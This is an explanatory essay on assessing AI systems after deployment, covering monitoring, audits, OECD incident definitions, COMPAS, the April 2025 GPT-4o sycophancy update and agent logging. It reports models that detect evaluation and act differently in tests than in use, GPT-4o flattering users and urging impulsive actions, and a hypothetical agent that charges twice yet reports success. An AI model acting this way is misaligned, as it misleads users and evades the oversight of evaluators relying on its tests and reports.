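# Assessing the impact of AI systems after deployment: live audits and running records

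## What assessment after deployment is and why it covers more than review before release

Ex-post impact assessment is the study of how an artificial intelligence (AI) system has affected people and institutions since it went into use. Ex-ante assessment is the prediction of those effects before deployment. Both apply to systems that score loan applicants, rank patients, direct police patrols, choose what people see online or drive cars, and to chatbots and software agents used for almost any task.

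Assessments before release (ex ante) and after it (ex post) draw on different evidence. *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* (Watkins, Moss and colleagues, 2021) compares assessment practice in five fields, including environmental protection, privacy and human rights. According to the paper, an ex ante assessor reasons from earlier uses of similar systems, measurements in test environments and records of how the developers built the system. An ex post assessor studies the system in use through field observation, interviews and measured outcomes, and then has to establish what the system caused and what would have happened without it.

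### Assessment, monitoring and audit in one hospital

Suppose a hospital wants to buy a model that reads the records of emergency department patients and flags those likely to get worse. Before signing the contract, the hospital carries out an ex-ante assessment by running the model on ten thousand old cases and listing the dangers: missed patients, false alarms, and lower accuracy for some ethnic groups.

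Once the model is live, somebody monitors it by counting its alarms each week, comparing them with what happened to the patients, and watching for drift, meaning a change over time in the model's inputs, behaviour or accuracy. Six months after launch, an outside team carries out a live audit, a deliberate test of a system in service against a stated question or standard. The team submits pairs of invented patients who differ only in recorded ethnicity and checks the scores against the hospital's rule on equal treatment.

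After a year, the hospital's board wants to know whether the model made patients better or worse off, and what else changed because of it. For example, nurses may now check less often on patients the model has not flagged. The board needs an ex-post assessment to answer these questions. The assessor will use the weekly counts and the audit, but neither is enough to answer them.

Monitoring is the part of assessment after deployment that people most easily mistake for the whole. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), define it as any type of measurement, possibly continuous, once a system is in at least partial working operation. They cover the system and the components that interact with it directly, but leave out social indicators and broad economic trends. The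 nurse's shorter rounds are near the limit of that scope and crowding on some other ward is probably outside it, but the board would want to hear about both. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) assigns the monitoring of drift and system stability to developers, and the monitoring of clinical workflow safety to the organisations that adopt the product. It also warns that data silos may limit monitoring across organisations.

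An audit needs a standard, and its result can depend on which standard is chosen. In *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) recall the dispute over COMPAS, a tool in American criminal justice that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica reported racial disparities in the tool's false positive rate, which is how often people who did not reoffend had received a high-risk score, and argued that the tool discriminated against Black defendants. The developer answered that the scores were calibrated across groups, so a given score meant the same likelihood of reoffending for defendants of any group. Both sides relied on the same data but disagreed about what fairness requires, so more monitoring would not have settled the dispute.

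### From environmental statements to algorithms

Impact assessment began with the environment. The US National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 requires federal agencies to evaluate how a proposed action would affect the "quality of the human environment" and to publish an environmental impact statement. The public debate takes place before work begins, while objectors can still change the plan. In human rights assessment, by contrast, a company typically hires experts to examine how its business is already affecting people's rights, then decides for itself what, if anything, to change.

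In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, written for the AI Now Institute, a research group, Reisman, Schultz and colleagues (2018) applied the model of environmental impact assessment to software that public agencies use to make decisions. They proposed that an agency disclose each system, assess it and invite public comment before committing to it, and that the public be able to challenge a poor assessment. They did not want to tie review to purchasing alone, because systems provided for free could then go unreviewed. In one of their cases, the data analysis company Palantir gave its platform to the New Orleans police free of charge, which made the arrangement less visible to the city council. After journalists exposed it, the mayor's office let the contract lapse.

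Most of that scheme applies before a system is deployed, but two parts apply afterward. Agencies would renew each assessment on a schedule, such as every two years, and outside researchers would get access to the deployed system to track its impacts over time.

By 2020 people were using "audit" and "impact assessment" for several activities. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Examining the Black Box*, published that year with the charity DataKind UK, sorted them into four types.

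| Term | When | Who does it | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias audit | After deployment | Researchers, journalists, data scientists | Social-science experiments on discrimination |
| Regulatory inspection | After deployment, sometimes continuing | Regulators, auditors, compliance staff | Financial and other regulatory audits |
| Algorithmic risk assessment | Before deployment, sometimes continuing | Those who build or commission the system | Environmental and data protection assessments |
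| Algorithmic impact evaluation | After deployment | Researchers, policymakers | Evaluation of public policies |

Bias audits and regulatory inspections are both live audits. A bias audit tests one narrow hypothesis by comparing a system's inputs with its outputs, much as social scientists send employers identical job applications under different names. A regulatory inspection is broader and needs the cooperation of whoever runs the system. Risk assessment is done before deployment (ex ante). Canada's federal government has required officials since April 2020 to fill in an online questionnaire that sets a risk level for each automated decision system. Algorithmic impact evaluation is another name for assessment after deployment (ex post). In 2020 the institute described it as an established method from other fields that was still new to algorithms.

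The institute's example of an impact evaluation comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. In 2016 the county gave its child welfare staff a tool that assigns a risk score to each referral, to help them decide whether to investigate. Two years later researchers at Stanford compared outcomes before and after the tool was introduced. Accuracy improved moderately among the referrals that staff chose to investigate and fell slightly among those they set aside. The number of investigations stopped declining. The researchers found no large or consistent differences between racial or age groups.

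This kind of result is hard to get from a review before release because it concerns what staff did with the scores. The result is also incomplete. The researchers pointed to further work on how these changes relate to children's safety and wellbeing, which the agency exists to protect, and other reviews of the tool reached conflicting conclusions.

### Why the later assessment is broader

Watkins and colleagues argue that the timing of an assessment determines which impacts an assessor can see. In their account, defenders of early review point out that a design can still change, while defenders of later review reply that the impacts we are least equipped to predict are likely to be the most important to observe. Those impacts, the latter argue, may only become knowable once a system has settled into a particular social setting.

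Credit scores, which the same paper discusses, are an example. Financial firms developed them for reselling bundles of debt, but landlords now use them to assess tenants, and insurers use them to set premiums. A thorough, competent review of the original product could have covered lending in detail without mentioning housing. The argument is based on the history of assessment regimes rather than a count of effects found early and late, so it shows that early review misses some impacts, but not how many.

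*A Review of the Role of Causality in Developing Trustworthy AI Systems* (Ganguly, Fazlija and colleagues, 2023), a computer science survey, takes a similar view. It describes ex-post assessment as work that assessors often do while the system operates, using its "running record", real-time audits and other evaluations. A running record is the information that accumulates while a system is in use, such as logs, outcomes, complaints and version history. The hospital's record would include every score with its time and model version, what the nurse did next and how the patient fared.

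The assessor can also pick up effects as they emerge, without waiting for the end of the year as in the older model of a retrospective study.

Ganguly and colleagues also explain why assessment after deployment is generally broader. Before release, assessors often have settled metrics for each type of impact, such as average carbon dioxide emissions or total financial cost, but once the system is running they have to decide what counts as an impact. The survey's examples include recommender systems that gradually make an online marketplace's content more alike, surgical robots that add to the complexity and errors they were supposed to reduce, and people who learn from a system's explanations how to manipulate its decisions. All of these take time, or other people's reactions, to develop.

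A drawback of the open list is that two hospitals that each decide what matters as they go may end up with findings nobody can compare.

Deployment also brings in users whom no test set contains. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* notes that real questions often differ greatly from those in academic evaluation sets, and that clinicians and the public keep changing how they phrase requests as they gain experience with a model. In the hospital, a nurse who has seen fifty false alarms may start to ignore the alarms. Testing on the ten thousand old cases could not have revealed this, because no nurse in those cases saw an alarm.

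The model may also behave differently after deployment. Rao and colleagues point out that AI systems can give different outputs for the same input, and that some models have detected that they were being evaluated, so they may act differently in tests than in use.

*Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026), which draws on ten years of community-led audits, argues that "a system is not yet an impact", and that evaluators need to attend to outcomes much more than they need access to a model's internal parameters. Official registries sometimes miss whole populations, such as migrant children in one of the paper's cases. A model built on such a registry will miss them too, as will any evaluation that relies on the same data, unless the evaluator models the missing people separately. The paper also states that impact data of this kind does not currently exist. Assessors therefore have to build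 the wider view that deployment offers, often from scratch.

An assessor after deployment must also estimate the counterfactual, which is what would have happened to the same people without the system. Deaths in the emergency department might fall in the model's first year because the winter was mild. An assessor can compare forecasts with and without the model before release, but afterward can observe only what happened with it and must estimate the alternative using causal methods, each with its own assumptions. In the Allegheny comparison, we can credit the tool and the policy around it with halting the decline in investigations only if we assume that the decline would otherwise have continued.

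Assessment after deployment is broader than review before release. It is also more demanding, because a finding of impact is a claim that the system caused the effect, while a forecast can be useful even if it is vague about causes.

### What a clean test leaves open

Even a test that resembled real use perfectly would run into a limit of arithmetic. Say a developer runs *n* independent tests and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with the result, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the one that makes this chance equal to 5%:

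(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is approximately −*p*, so the bound is *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

Ten thousand tests without a failure are thus consistent with a failure rate as high as 3 in 10,000. At that rate, the chatbot, with 10 million uses a day, would fail 3,000 times a day, and the hospital model, which scores 100 patients a day, would fail about eleven times a year. To lower the chatbot's upper limit to one failure a day, its developer would need 30 million tests without a failure.

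The true rate may be far below the ceiling, or zero. But the ceiling is optimistic, because it assumes that the tests are a random sample of later use. It also averages over all patients. If 1% of the test cases come from a particular group of patients, then *n* for that group is 100, and the ceiling for them is about 3%. The formula also doesn't cover harms that the testers had no way of recognising as failures.

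Once the chatbot is in service, a fault that occurs in 3 of every 10,000 answers will appear about 3,000 times on the first day. These failures may still go unnoticed, because the log of 10 million answers doesn't mark which ones are failures.

Rao and colleagues give three purposes for measurement after deployment:

- to validate that a system operates reliably and as expected in real conditions;
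- to track unforeseen outputs and drift;
- to identify unexpected consequences of putting AI into new or changing settings.

A test before release can address reliability, within the 3/*n* limit, and can provoke some surprising outputs. But it cannot track drift that has not yet begun, and it can reveal little about unexpected consequences. The report that identifies these purposes draws on a review of 87 papers and three workshops in 2025, attended by about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. It documents a demand for monitoring and many obstacles to it, with much more agreement that monitoring is necessary than on how to do it. One participant remarked that it is often unclear what exactly to monitor and how.

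### The objection that the evidence comes too late

If some effects appear only in use, some people have to suffer them before anyone can assess them. Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) raise this objection in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, a Google DeepMind paper. They argue that evidence gathered after the fact "arrives too late" to guide development and deployment, and so too late to prevent real harm or to avoid lock-in, where a harmful technology has become too entrenched to remove easily. By the time the hospital's board reads its report, the patients the model missed have already come to harm. The hospital may also have cut the night staff it would need to go back to working without the model.

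Weidinger and colleagues add that impact assessments depend on qualitative or observational data about long, complex processes. This makes it hard to prove what caused an effect, so the evidence may be disputed as well as late.

They recommend forecasts and experiments to get some evidence earlier. The obvious candidate is a pilot in one ward. This helps, but the same paper concedes that small trials can mislead, because large-scale adoption may set off adjustments that cancel the effect found in the trial. A realistic pilot is also already a deployment, because it involves real patients.

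Weidinger and colleagues invoke Collingridge's dilemma, an old problem in the study of technology. Evaluation has the most power to shape a technology early on, when information about it is poorest, and little power later, when the information is good. They think software eases the dilemma somewhat because developers can update it after release, at a cost, and they conclude that a system should be evaluated at several points in its life, including after deployment. But Vadlamani and colleagues argue that live systems must be corrected quickly, which leaves no time to retrain the whole model.

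The objection is stronger when the harm cannot be undone. A bank that finds its model wrongly refused a group of applicants can reopen their files and compensate them, but nobody can undo a patient's death. When harm is irreversible, the objection is a decisive reason not to release a system on a promise to check it later. It is not a reason to skip the later check, because evidence of effects that nobody predicted will come late or not at all.

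Review before release and assessment after deployment depend on each other, and a good part of the later assessment has to begin before deployment. Watkins and colleagues describe records of design choices, made before release, as a prerequisite for any later forensic investigation. Suppose a hospital finds that its model under-rates patients who arrive by ambulance. Investigators will want to know which patients the developers trained it on and what they decided to leave out, but they may never find out if nobody recorded it at the time. Investigators also need a baseline, and the Ada Lovelace Institute observed that private-sector evaluations may lack sufficient evidence about the population before the system arrived. If no one counted the nurses' rounds before the model went live, no one can show afterwards that the number fell.

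Findings from use can also improve review before release. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes post-deployment assessment as comparing real outcomes with the earlier risk analysis and looking for newly emerging risks. The next forecaster can then use the errors in that analysis to decide where to look. Rao and colleagues likewise expect findings from use to improve both system design and the tests before release. A hospital that has learned about its nurses' rounds can add them to the list of dangers for the next model it buys, and start counting them early enough. So far this seldom happens routinely, and *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* treats a codified feedback loop of this kind as work still to be done.

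## Deciding what counts as an impact while the system is running

When a hospital starts counting its nurses' rounds, it has decided that fewer rounds would be an impact of its model. Neither the software nor the contract defined that impact. Older kinds of assessment are limited to a named subject, such as privacy or the environment (land, water and air). Software has no such limit because people keep putting it to new uses, as landlords did with credit scores. *Assembling Accountability*, a study by the American research institute Data & Society, concludes that no existing process supplies a definition of impact that assessors of algorithms could simply adopt.

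### Impact and harm

Data & Society uses the example of a hiring algorithm to explain the difference between impact and harm. The harm is that a rejected applicant unfairly misses out on a job. The impact is something an assessor can measure, which might be a gap between the algorithm's error rates for men and for women.

Calling a gap between groups an impact implies that the algorithm caused the gap and that the gap's size tracks the harm. Either claim can be false while the other is true. Suppose a hiring algorithm wrongly rejects 10% of qualified men and 20% of qualified women. The employer could close the gap by changing the algorithm so that it wrongly rejects 20% of qualified men too. The measured impact would fall to zero, but the algorithm would still reject just as many qualified women.

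Watkins and colleagues say that choosing what to count is an ethical decision, because it puts some people's concerns ahead of others'. They also think the choice favours whatever is easy to measure. A city can easily estimate how a building project will affect its tax revenue, but not how it will affect a neighbourhood's sense of community. In 2016 the city council of Menlo Park, California, commissioned a fiscal assessment of a proposed development. According to Data & Society, the consultants expressed the effects on schools, street safety and employment as effects on the city's budget. This let the council compare them, but the result would have left out any resident's loss that cost the city nothing.

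The impacts an assessment reports can be very different from the harm people suffered. In 2018 Facebook hired the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility to assess its effects on human rights in Myanmar, after more than half a million Rohingya had fled to Bangladesh. The consultants interviewed about 60 people, including some whose rights may have been affected, and reported impacts on security, privacy, freedom of expression and other rights. According to Data & Society, their report never uses the word "refugee" or a synonym for it. It refers to "rights holders", a standard term in human rights work that doesn't describe what happened to these people.

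An assessor who looks only for malfunctions will miss some harms. Facial recognition can lead to a wrongful arrest when it matches the wrong face, but it can also deter people from attending a protest when it works as its makers intended. Accuracy figures don't measure that deterrent effect.

### What NIST's six categories capture

Rao and colleagues, who wrote the NIST report on monitoring, sort measurement after deployment into six categories. The table applies them to the hospital, where the user is the nurse rather than the patients.

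| Category | What it measures | Hospital example | Does it capture effects on people beyond the user? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Weekly accuracy of the scores | Partly: patients bear the errors |
| Operational | Whether the infrastructure gives consistent service | Outages and delayed alarms | Only as a by-product |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact | How often nurses ignore an alarm | Seldom: the nurse is the subject |
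| Security | Exposure to attack and misuse | Attempts to extract patient records | When the victim is someone else |
| Compliance | Adherence to laws, standards and policies | The rule on equal treatment | Where a rule protects them |
| Large-scale impacts | Properties of the system with wide downstream effects | Crowding on other wards | Yes, this is its purpose |

Only the last category is mainly about people who never use the system, and even its definition refers to properties of the system itself. This is because the report's scope excludes indicators for society as a whole. It may also reflect how the NIST team built the categories. The team drafted them from 23 papers, with groupings suggested by three language models, and revised them after workshops with practitioners. The categories cover well what people who run AI systems want to measure, but people affected by those systems might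 have chosen different ones.

Workshop participants were still asking how to define large-scale impact. Rao and colleagues list metrics for benefits to people as a gap, and point to a difficulty with incident logs, which record one event at a time. A harm spread over thousands of people may be invisible in any single case. If every patient without an alarm waits ten minutes longer for a nurse, nobody will file an incident report, but with 90 such patients a day, the delays add up to 15 hours.

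Vadlamani and colleagues turn the same six categories into types of audit. They note that auditing large-scale impacts often requires long-term observation and expertise from several disciplines, because the effects may change over time and differ between settings.

### The OECD's incidents and hazards

Governments have put more work into defining harmful events than into defining impact. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) sets out definitions for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. It draws on more than 30 existing frameworks, and experts and officials deliberated for over 18 months, according to the OECD's *Name it to tame it*.

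An AI incident is an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to one of four kinds of harm:

- damage to people's health, including their mental health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

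An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to one of the same harms. If the hospital's model misses a patient who then gets worse because they weren't treated, that is an incident. If a nurse happens to notice in time, it is a near miss, which Perset and Aranda class as a hazard. An assessor has to judge what caused a harm to record an incident, but what might have happened to record a hazard, and careful people can easily disagree about what is plausible.

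The definitions are usefully broad in some ways, covering misuse, uses the maker never intended, and interactions between several AI systems. A "serious" incident involves death or comparably grave harm, and small incidents can add up to a serious one. Perset and Aranda aligned this term with the draft of the European Union's AI Act. An AI disaster is a serious incident that disrupts a community and may exceed its capacity to cope.

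These definitions are incomplete for an ex-post assessment, though. They leave out benefits, do not require a comparison with what would have happened otherwise, and do not set a period of observation. Each country also decides for itself what counts as serious.

The OECD's monitor collects AI incidents and hazards from news reports, and by early December 2026 it listed about 19,660 of them. A conference talk on the same data, *AI Incidents Analysis and Trends* (2026), reported that the number was rising while the rate per AI-related news event stayed level. The monitor's website describes their share of news coverage as falling. A reader could conclude that AI is causing more harm, about as much or less, depending on the denominator and the period. None of these figures is a rate of harm per use, because the denominator is news coverage. To calculate one, an assessor would need the exposure,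 meaning the number of opportunities for an event to occur.

### A definition in six parts

An assessor can apply a definition only if it specifies the outcome, the affected population, the comparison, the time window, the severity and the threshold for action. If the hospital suspects that nurses check less often on patients the model has not flagged, it might write the following definition.

| Part | The hospital's definition |
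|---|---|
| Outcome | Late transfers: emergency moves to intensive care after two hours or more without a bedside check |
| Affected population | Emergency department patients the model did not flag |
| Comparison | Patients from the year before launch whom the model would not have flagged, identified by running it on their records |
| Time window | Twelve months, beginning two months after launch so that staff have time to settle into the new routine |
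| Severity | Three grades: no lasting effect, lasting injury, death |
| Threshold for action | A rise of one late transfer per 1,000 patients starts a review; a death that reviewers link to a missed check restores the old schedule of rounds at once |

Abnormal blood pressure readings would be an easier outcome to count, but nurses who check on patients less often take fewer readings, so the count could fall as care got worse.

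The choice of population can determine whether a system appears to help or harm. Suppose the hospital sees 36,000 emergency patients in the year and the model flags 4,000 of them. Among flagged patients, late transfers fall from 30 per 1,000 to 10 per 1,000, or from 120 cases to 40. Among the other 32,000, they rise from 4 per 1,000 to 6 per 1,000, or from 128 cases to 192. The total for all patients falls from 248 to 232. A board that defined the population as all patients would see a modest improvement and might never learn of the 64 additional cases among patients the model did not flag.

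Both figures are correct. The board may decide that 80 fewer cases in one group justify 64 more in the other, but it can only make that decision if someone has counted the groups separately.

The time window and the threshold also matter. A three-month window could end before nurses have changed their habits. Without a threshold, the hospital can watch the number climb for a year and discuss it at every meeting without deciding whether the rise counts as an impact.

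### One set of records and two verdicts on COMPAS

The dispute over COMPAS, a tool that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending, was about which outcome to measure. In *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, Larson, Mattu and colleagues (2016) describe how ProPublica compared the tool's scores with whether defendants reoffended over the following two years. Among defendants rated at higher risk, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended. By this measure the tool treated the two groups about equally, and Northpointe, its developer, relied on measures of this kind.

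ProPublica also found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool had rated about 45% of Black defendants at higher risk, against 23% of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, it had made the opposite error more often for white defendants, rating 48% of them at low risk, against 28% of Black defendants.

The two measures are useful to different people. A judge wants to know how likely a person with a high score is to reoffend, while a defendant who will not reoffend wants to know the chance of getting a high score anyway. ProPublica made much the same point in its reply to Northpointe. It argued that the company's test served its customers, mainly judges, and that the results looked very different from the defendants' side.

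Could a better tool have satisfied both? Generally not, if the groups reoffend at different rates. Let *p* be the share of a group that reoffends, *v* the share of high-risk ratings that prove correct, and *m* the share of reoffenders the tool misses. In a group of *N* people, the tool correctly flags (1 − *m*)*pN* of them. For each correct flag there are (1 − *v*)/*v* wrong ones. Dividing the wrong flags by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

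false positive rate = (1 − *m*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *p*/(1 − *p*)

If *v* and *m* are the same for two groups but *p* differs, the false positive rates must differ too, unless the tool never flags anyone wrongly or catches no reoffenders. For example, suppose there are two groups of 1,000 people, and 500 reoffend in the first and 300 in the second. The tool catches 60% of reoffenders in each group, and 60% of its flags are correct. In the first group it flags 500 people, 200 of them wrongly, which is 40% of the 500 who do not reoffend. In the second it flags 300 people, 120 of them wrongly, which is 17% of the 700 who do not reoffend.

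Vadlamani and colleagues describe an auditing tool, AVOIR, that confirms ProPublica's claim under one specification of fairness and Northpointe's under the other. They consider fairness the easier case, since regulators have at least written down some tests for it. Much work on safety still proceeds as if people will recognise unsafe behaviour when they see it.

The choice of measure also affects how much an error in the records matters. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) reports that ProPublica's data contained too many reoffenders because of a mistake in applying the cutoff date for screening. The data gave a two-year reoffending rate of 45.1%, compared with a corrected rate of 36.2%. The mistake distorted the share of high-risk ratings that proved correct, but it barely changed the false positive rate, which is calculated only among people who did not reoffend. If we remove 100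 reoffenders at random from the first group above, correct flags fall from 300 to 240 and the share of flags that are correct falls from 60% to 55%, while the false positive rate stays at 200 out of 500.

ProPublica's main finding therefore survives the correction. That doesn't make its definition of fairness the right one.

### Revising the definition

The hospital's six-part definition of impact covers only the emergency department. Suppose that five months after launch, the complaints file for a general ward upstairs contains several letters about long waits for pain relief. Patients have been moving upstairs earlier because of the model, and the ward is full. The definition doesn't include this effect, so the assessor has to revise it while the system is running.

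The letters are the unexpected signal, which can also come from staff, journalists or software that groups similar records. The assessor opens a provisional category, "delays on receiving wards", and tags anything that might belong in it. The category should be loose at this stage because its purpose is to collect examples, and nobody should publish a rate from it.

Once there are enough examples, the assessor writes a definition with all six parts. The outcome might be a wait of more than an hour between a patient's request for pain relief and the dose. The population might be every patient on that ward, including those who never passed through the emergency department. The assessor should include a few borderline cases with a ruling on each. Two people can then independently label the same 100 records. If they often disagree, the wording is still too vague.

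The assessor then relabels past records, going back through the medication logs to well before the launch. Otherwise the new category would start at zero on the day someone created it, and the chart would show a surge that never happened. If the ward did not record the time of requests until March, the assessor must mark the earlier months as unknown rather than enter zeros.

Finally, the assessor gives the definition a version number and a date, and records why it changed and who approved the change. The assessor labels every later chart with the version it uses.

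Public collections of AI failures go through similar stages. In its roundup for February to April 2026, the AI Incident Database (2026) noted a pronounced cluster of incidents involving AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves. The next roundup, for May to July, gives a written description of this kind of incident. The description covers agents, and other systems that rely partly on AI, when they take actions such as moving money or changing somebody's account. It also includes tests and deliberate attacks, which are borderline cases that a definition needs to settle.

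According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, language models have classified the monitor's news events since November 2024, replacing older machine learning techniques. The OECD began relabelling earlier events by the new method and kept an archive of the old one. Under the new method, an event is labelled a hazard if most of the articles about it describe a hazard, even if it was first classified as an incident, so the monitor's counts depend partly on how journalists cover events.

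### When the assessor wants a particular answer

An assessor who is free to revise the definition of an impact can use that freedom to cheat. One whose contract depends on the model's vendor might see the 64 additional late transfers, argue that the hospital should care about all its patients, and change the population accordingly. The report would then show an improvement of 16 cases instead of a harm, and every number in it would be true. An assessor hostile to the vendor could do the reverse. Either could also do this unintentionally, because people tend to look harder for flaws in a definition when they dislike its result.

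One safeguard is to fix the rules for revision before any results come in. The hospital might allow changes only once a quarter, require a written reason that does not refer to the result, and give the final say to a committee that includes patients. A second safeguard is to continue the old count alongside the new one, so that if the assessor changes the population in June, readers can see how the change affected the count.

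The third safeguard is to test a new definition on fresh data. Suppose an assessor tries 20 definitions on the same records, and each has a 5% chance of showing an effect where none exists. If the results are independent, the chance of at least one false effect is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. An effect found in the records from January to June should therefore appear again in those from July to December before anyone treats it as established.

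These rules are a convincing safeguard against convenient redefinitions, but patients keep waiting for pain relief while the hospital collects six more months of data. How long to wait can depend on how severe the harm is. The hospital could add a nurse to the ward based on the provisional category alone, and wait for confirmation before deciding whether to withdraw the model. The rules also do nothing about an assessor who avoids revising the definition at all, which can hide a harm just as well as changing it. Participants in NIST's workshops mentioned a related problem, the streetlight effect, which is the habit of searching where data are already plentiful.

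### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI ran into this second problem when an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, made it sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as a pattern of responses that win human approval, often through flattery or agreement, without being any better. OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong, both unusually frank about the company's tests.

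OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One change added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before launch, the company's offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of test questions, generally looked good. So did the A/B tests, in which a small number of users get the new model and the company compares their ratings and usage with everyone else's. Some staff who tried the model by hand said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and did not name sycophancy as the problem. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users and with high-stakes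 topics such as suicide and health.

None of the checks required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, already discouraged it. Researchers at the company were also studying related problems such as emotional reliance. OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the good quantitative results and decided to launch.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. The company watched early use and feedback for two days, and by Sunday it could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the shorter of the two accounts.

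Of the six parts of a definition, the A/B test had an outcome (approval), a population (the users who tried the model) and a comparison (the existing model). Its main weakness was the outcome, because people often approve of flattery. The time window was also a weakness. In its shorter account, OpenAI admits that it focused too much on short-term feedback and paid too little attention to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The ratings also could not capture effects on anyone other than the user. OpenAI lists fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions among the update's faults, and either might harm a user's family even when the user gives the answer a thumbs-up.

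OpenAI's accounts show that the model's behaviour changed and that its tests missed the change. They include no count of the people who were harmed, so the episode is stronger evidence about the tests than about the size of the impact.

The company then revised its release checks. It began adding evaluations for sycophancy and undertook to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence came from proxy measurements or testers' judgement and the A/B results looked good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight, let volunteers try some models before release, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. Neither account specifies how much sycophancy would stop a release or how it would be measured.

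## Keeping a running record that can be used and trusted

The hospital's assessor could count delays in pain relief back to before the launch only because the ward already kept medication logs. An assessor can revise a definition later, but cannot recover data that nobody recorded.

Whoever sets up the logging has to guess what later assessors will need. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the European edition of a draft international standard on logging, states that developers cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running, and that this can change afterwards as users' needs and operating conditions change.

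### What an entry should contain

Some fields are useful for almost any system. The table gives invented examples of them for a bank's credit model and for one step taken by a software agent moving a customer's trip from Thursday to Friday.

| Field | Loan decision | One step by the trip agent |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 3 March 2026, 10:14:05 | Step 9 of 14, sent at 16:40:07 |
| System and prompt version | Credit model 4.2, with a cut-off of 10% | Model version, standing instructions, permitted tools |
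| Input | Income, debts and months in current job, as the model received them | The customer's request and everything the agent had read so far |
| Output | Refuse | Pay for the Friday flight |
| Confidence | 12% estimated chance of default | Often none |
| Tool calls | Query to a credit bureau, and its reply | Payment request, and its result (a timeout) |
| Human override | A loan officer reviewed the refusal and let it stand | None; the customer approved the plan at step 3 |
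| Affected person or group | Applicant 58213, aged 40 to 49 | The customer |
| Eventual outcome | Cannot be observed, because there was no loan | Charged twice, refunded three weeks later |

The record needs to show the inputs as the model received them, because these can differ from the data in the applicant's file. If the bank's link to its payroll data briefly fails and sends the model an income of zero, the file will still contain the correct income, and an assessor who reads only the file will be unable to explain the refusal.

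The bank should also record reviews that changed nothing, because a log of overrides alone doesn't show whether an officer agreed with the model or never looked at the case.

If the credit model is a fixed formula, an assessor can recalculate its score from the version and the input. That doesn't work for most language models, whose answers to the same input vary, so the log has to include the answer.

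### The trace of an agent

The loan decision fits in one row, but the trip involves the travel firm that deploys the agent, its model supplier, an airline, a hotel booking site and a payment company. Suppose the agent finds a seat on Friday, changes the hotel booking and asks the payment company to charge the customer's card. The charge goes through, but the reply arrives too late and the request times out. The agent sends the request again, so the customer pays twice, and the agent reports that it has moved the trip.

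If the log held only the customer's request and the agent's final message, this task would look like a success. An assessor needs the trace, an ordered log of every input, model output, tool call and result in one task. The trace contains the second payment request and the timeout that led to it.

Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, describe a similar record that runs from the source data through the decision and action to the effect, with one entry for each handoff between agents. They also distinguish between the model's output, the agent's decision and the agent's action. In the example, the model produced text that called for a second payment, and the travel firm's software turned that text into a real request. If the software should have blocked a repeated charge, the firm could fix the fault without changing the model.

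The trace is hard to put together because each company has its own format and clock. Suppose the first charge went through at 16:40:08 and the agent sent its second request at 16:40:13. If the payment company's clock runs eight seconds fast, it will log the first charge at 16:40:16. An assessor who sorts the entries by time will then place both charges after the second request, and may blame the payment company for charging twice on one request.

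The travel firm can prevent this by giving the task an identifier, sending it with every request and noting which step prompted each new one. The order of the steps then no longer depends on clocks. But all the other companies have to store the identifier too.

### What each party cannot see

Participants in NIST's workshops said that logging across distributed infrastructure is difficult. Rao and colleagues quote a technical reason from Biswas, who writes that communication delays make it impossible to record the states of all agents in a system at one instant.

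Even perfect logs would give each company only part of the information. The payment company has two valid requests from a regular client and no reason to suspect that the second was a mistake. The model's supplier has the input and output text, but not the customer's bank statement. Bommasani and colleagues, whom Rao and colleagues quote, found that this is a persistent problem for developers of large general-purpose models. A developer doesn't know how people are using its model unless the deployer monitors that use or passes on what its own customers report.

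Deployers also lack information. Workshop participants complained that they couldn't see what outside suppliers' applications would do with their data. Some employers don't know which systems their staff use, because staff take some of their questions to personal accounts, and the employer has no record of those exchanges.

Sharing activity logs would help, but Pratt and Tanjaya, also quoted in the NIST report, point out that the logs may contain personal data that a company cannot legally share without consent. Privacy promises to business customers can also prevent sharing. Some participants added that organisations may want to withhold information that would be useful to society but awkward for them.

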